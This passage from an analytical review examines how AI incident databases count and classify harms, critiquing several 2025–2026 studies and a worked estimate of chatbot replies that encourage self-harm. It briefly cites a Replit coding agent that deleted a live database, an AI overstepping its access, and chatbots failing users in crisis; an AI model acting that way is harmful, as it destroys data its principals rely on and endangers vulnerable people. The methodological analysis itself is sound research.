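| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 242 (28%) |
| Unreliable behaviour | 8 | 4.27 | 440 (50%) |
| Harmful or biased output | 13 | 4.24 | 283 (32%) |
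| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 270 (31%) |

The mismatch between developers' ratings and incident counts is most striking for the original training data. In the survey, 96% of developers rated it very or extremely important, but it accounted for four incidents. Irresponsible use, which received the lowest score, accounted for nearly a third of incidents. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to misuse.

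The survey scores are weak support for that, because they all lie between 4.21 and 4.56 and the respondents evidently thought everything mattered. The interviews are a little more informative, since people had to raise concerns themselves, but only 16 people took part. Their products also differed from those in the database. Four-fifths of the interviewees worked on language applications, compared with 38% of the incidents, and many incidents involved cars and cameras.

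The small numbers for data also don't mean that developers worry too much about it. Gao and colleagues note that the database shows failures from the user's side, and a user can see a car run a red light but not what a company trained its model on. EchoLeak could have exposed the private data of many organisations, but a flaw of that kind doesn't add to the count of 18 leaks if the editors don't record it as an incident.

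These two studies also show how much an analyst can change a result without changing the records. Both used the AI Incident Database as it stood in January 2025, with almost the same number of incidents. Rao and colleagues put 24% of them under system safety, failures and limitations, while Gao and colleagues put 50% under unreliable behaviour, a similar-sounding category. Rao and colleagues' shares add up to 100%, so an incident they counted as bias could not also count as a system failure. Gao and colleagues let an incident belong to both categories. Anyone who quotes either percentage as the share of AI incidents due to unreliable technology should also explain the labelling rule.

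### Pooling three databases

Researchers can combine several collections to try to avoid the peculiarities of any one. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) pooled 9,705 news articles from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor to study how people respond to AI failures. A language model found descriptions of a response in 6,893 of the articles.

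Popchanovska and colleagues started from an MIT taxonomy of 23 kinds of mitigation, compiled from 13 published frameworks. The frameworks recommend measures such as audits, access controls and staged releases. The news articles also described court cases, fines, product withdrawals and denials by companies. To cover these, the researchers added nine subcategories, most of them in four new categories, including "Avoidance & Denial".

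The paper reports a 67% increase in the taxonomy's coverage. The model assigned 14,365 labels from old subcategories and 9,629 from new ones, and the 67% is the second number divided by the first. New subcategories therefore account for 40% of all 23,994 labels. The number of subcategories rose by 39%, from 23 to 32. Because one article could receive up to five labels, none of these figures measures the share of failures that the old taxonomy could not cover.

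Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that the three databases define incidents differently, but justify pooling them because all three document actual or potential harm. Pooling is reasonable for identifying kinds of response, such as court orders, which are the same whichever database contains the article. It is a poor basis for comparing how common the responses are, because the pool mixes AIAAIC's controversies with the OECD's hazards and each article is counted separately. If five articles about the Replit deletion all mentioned the refund, it would be counted five times. A repair that a company made without publicity would not be counted.

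The paper's title also overstates what this method can show. Sorting responses shows what companies, courts and governments did after a failure. To find out what worked, researchers would have to follow the systems and see whether they failed again. Masad's refund and his promised investigation would go into different subcategories, but neither label would show whether Replit's agent had become less likely to delete a database.

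### From 77 records to three cases

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, including McGregor, 2026) proposes a method called SORT for drawing conclusions about risk from incident records. Before counting anything, an analyst must specify the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. The resulting question has the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?"

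Their worked example compares conversations from 2024 and 2025 in which American users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |
| Matching records in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
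| Individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful conversations per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A reader of the raw OECD records would think the problem had grown almost tenfold. Most of the 77 were duplicates, follow-up stories about lawsuits or general articles about chatbots and suicide. Once Mengesha and colleagues had removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. (Four people were harmed in those three cases.)

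The AI Incident Database's 12 records for 2025 were six individual cases, three safety tests and three general accounts. The language model that counted the harm in each record gave totals of two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two of the general accounts, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. A single article can therefore raise the apparent harm count by four or five orders of magnitude.

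Since so few of these conversations reach a newspaper, Mengesha and colleagues estimated the totals another way. They began with ChatGPT's weekly users, about 140 million worldwide in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. They took 18% of these as American, then scaled up for other chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. For January 2024 the sum is:

**140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 34 million American users a week**

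By December 2025 the figure was about 243 million. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to 34 million people gives about 50,000 a week. Adding up the months gives an exposure of roughly 4 million conversations for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

To estimate harm from exposure, they used OpenAI's tests of how often its models gave an undesired answer in such conversations. They assumed a rate of 60% from January 2024 to July 2025, 20% in August and September 2025, and 8% for the rest of the year, as OpenAI introduced better models. The harm estimate for 2024 is 60% of 4 million, or 2.4 million. The rate of 0.60 in the last row of the table is therefore the 60% they assumed.

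The rate for 2025 is an average of the three assumed values, weighted by the number of conversations in each period. If the number of users grew steadily, those weights would be roughly 44%, 20% and 36%:

**0.44 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.36 × 0.08 ≈ 0.33**

The number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, but the number in which harm could occur tripled, so the estimated risk per conversation nearly halved. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", a term that refers to the rate. By their estimates, the number of harmful conversations still grew by 1.6 million.

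The result depends heavily on the 60% for 2024. OpenAI's figures do not cover models older than GPT-4o, so the value for the early months is a guess. If the true share for 2024 as a whole had been below 33%, the same figures for 2025 would mean that chatbots became more harmful per conversation. The result depends just as much on the later drop to 20% and 8%. If the share had stayed at 60% throughout 2025, there would have been 7.2 million harmful conversations and no improvement.

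Several other assumptions affect the totals more than the trend. OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations, and they may have done better in ordinary ones, which would make both estimates of harm too high. A user may also have several such conversations in a week, or one that lasts several weeks. Mengesha and colleagues apply the ChatGPT figures to every other chatbot. That became riskier as ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80% to 60%, and the figures may not reflect what happens on the companion apps popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known cases.

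The method also gives each possible verdict a weight. Mengesha and colleagues treated each of the four totals as uncertain, within a factor of two for harm and 1.5 for exposure. For harm in 2024, this means a range of 1.2 to 4.8 million, with 95% confidence. They then drew random values from these ranges many times and classified each result. The weights were 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating", in which the harm rate grows while exposure grows or holds steady.

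On the simulation's assumptions, a fall in the rate is about six times as likely as a rise, with a large remainder that supports neither. The 58.6% depends on those assumptions and should not be read as the probability that chatbots became safer. Mengesha and colleagues describe the factors of two and 1.5 as rough estimates, and other factors would give other weights. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although they had calculated harm from exposure. If they overestimated the number of American users by half, both totals would be too high by half and the rate would not change, but the simulation treats some of that shared error as uncertainty about the rate.

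Dividing the handful of recorded cases by the 4 million conversations also wouldn't show what fraction of harm gets reported, because the records mostly concern people who died or injured themselves, while the estimate concerns bad replies. Most people who received a bad reply presumably didn't die or injure themselves, and the reply may not have been the cause for those who did.

### Purpose, sources, access and resources

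All this evidence bears on the rival explanation that a collection's sources determine what it contains more than its purpose does. The most useful comparisons are those in which either the sources or the purpose changes while the other stays roughly the same.

When the sources are the same, purpose clearly affects what people include and what they call it. The AI Incident Database's editors had articles about EchoLeak but did not record it as an incident, while the CVE list gave the same flaw a number and a score. Rao and colleagues reached 24% and Gao and colleagues reached 50% from nearly the same records.

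Sources change the proportions just as clearly, even when the purpose stays the same. The Agent Incident Registry applies a single set of rules, yet the share of its records with realised harm ranged from 1% to 95% depending on the disclosure route. Sources can affect categories too. MIT's list of mitigations, first built from published frameworks, had no categories for lawsuits or denials until it was applied to news reports.

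The order of the steps between a harm and its record suggests that the totals depend more on a collection's sources than on its purpose. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters, and the people who run a news-based collection control only the last two: whether they pick up a report and whether it fits their definition. The earlier filters remove most failures before the collection's purpose can have any effect. A bug bounty or a law can act on those earlier filters by paying people to look for failures or requiring companies to report them.

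Another gap comes from unequal access to information. Like NHTSA, Kumar and colleagues collect records to help prevent failures, but only NHTSA can make a company supply missing details.

Resources probably explain most of the difference in size between the two databases. When Mengesha and colleagues compared them, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor had 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. Based on their purposes, we would expect a smaller gap, or even the reverse, because the OECD's definition of an incident excludes near misses and the AI Incident Database's includes them. The two also draw on many of the same news outlets, but the OECD has automated most of the work, while the AI Incident Database depends on human editors. Policymakers didn't want the software's duplicates and mislabelled flaws, so these errors are better evidence of the drawbacks of automation than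 of the OECD's aims.

None of these comparisons is an experiment, and a collection's purpose often affects which sources it uses. Overall, though, the rival explanation accounts for the counts but only partly for the categories. Purpose best explains why one collection calls an event a vulnerability and another calls it a fundamental rights harm. A collection's supply of reports is the first thing to check when explaining why it contains more deepfakes than data leaks.

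### Which corrections help

Dividing a count by exposure is the most direct way to turn it into a risk. Doing so made the Waymo crash figures informative and reversed the apparent trend for chatbots. It works only if the harm and the exposure refer to the same activity and the harm is counted consistently. For coding agents, nobody has published how many sessions in 2025 gave an agent the power to change a live database, so the Replit deletion could have been one failure in a thousand such sessions or one in ten million.

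For deliberate attacks, even the right denominator is hard to define, because failed attempts seldom become known. Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams and concluded that both were unclassifiable. They could classify fraud with cloned voices, but only by using everyone at risk as the denominator, which they admit is weak, instead of the people fraudsters had targeted.

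Comparing two periods instead of estimating a level can remove some of the bias in reporting, because a constant bias cancels:

**growth in records = growth in harm × change in the share recorded**

If journalists covered one case in ten in both years, the number of records would grow as fast as the harm. But individual cases of chatbot-related self-harm in the AI Incident Database rose from two to six just as lawsuits were drawing wide attention to the subject, so the share covered may have risen too. If that share doubled, the harm grew by only half. With so few cases, chance alone could also account for much of the rise.

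Separating disclosure routes is easier, since it needs only one more field in each record. It would stop anyone from averaging the Replit deletion and EchoLeak into a "50% harm rate", and would let readers use EchoLeak to design a defence before anyone is hurt. Separate counts would still not show how complete the reporting is through each route. Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak depends on what its own monitoring could detect, and outsiders cannot check the claim independently.

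Applying several taxonomies to the same records also helps, because a result that appears under only one of them, like the halving of "system failures" between two studies, is suspect. But extra labels can't recover a fact that no source contains. Incident 1152 has the machine-assigned label "lack of capability or robustness", which may well be true but doesn't explain why an agent in a development environment could reach the live database.

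Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and data from the companies that run AI systems to study harms that are private or spread thinly over many people, because better incident reporting would still miss most of them. They add that a full analysis would subtract the harm that AI prevents. For example, some people have presumably decided not to hurt themselves after talking to a chatbot, but these cases don't lead to incident reports.
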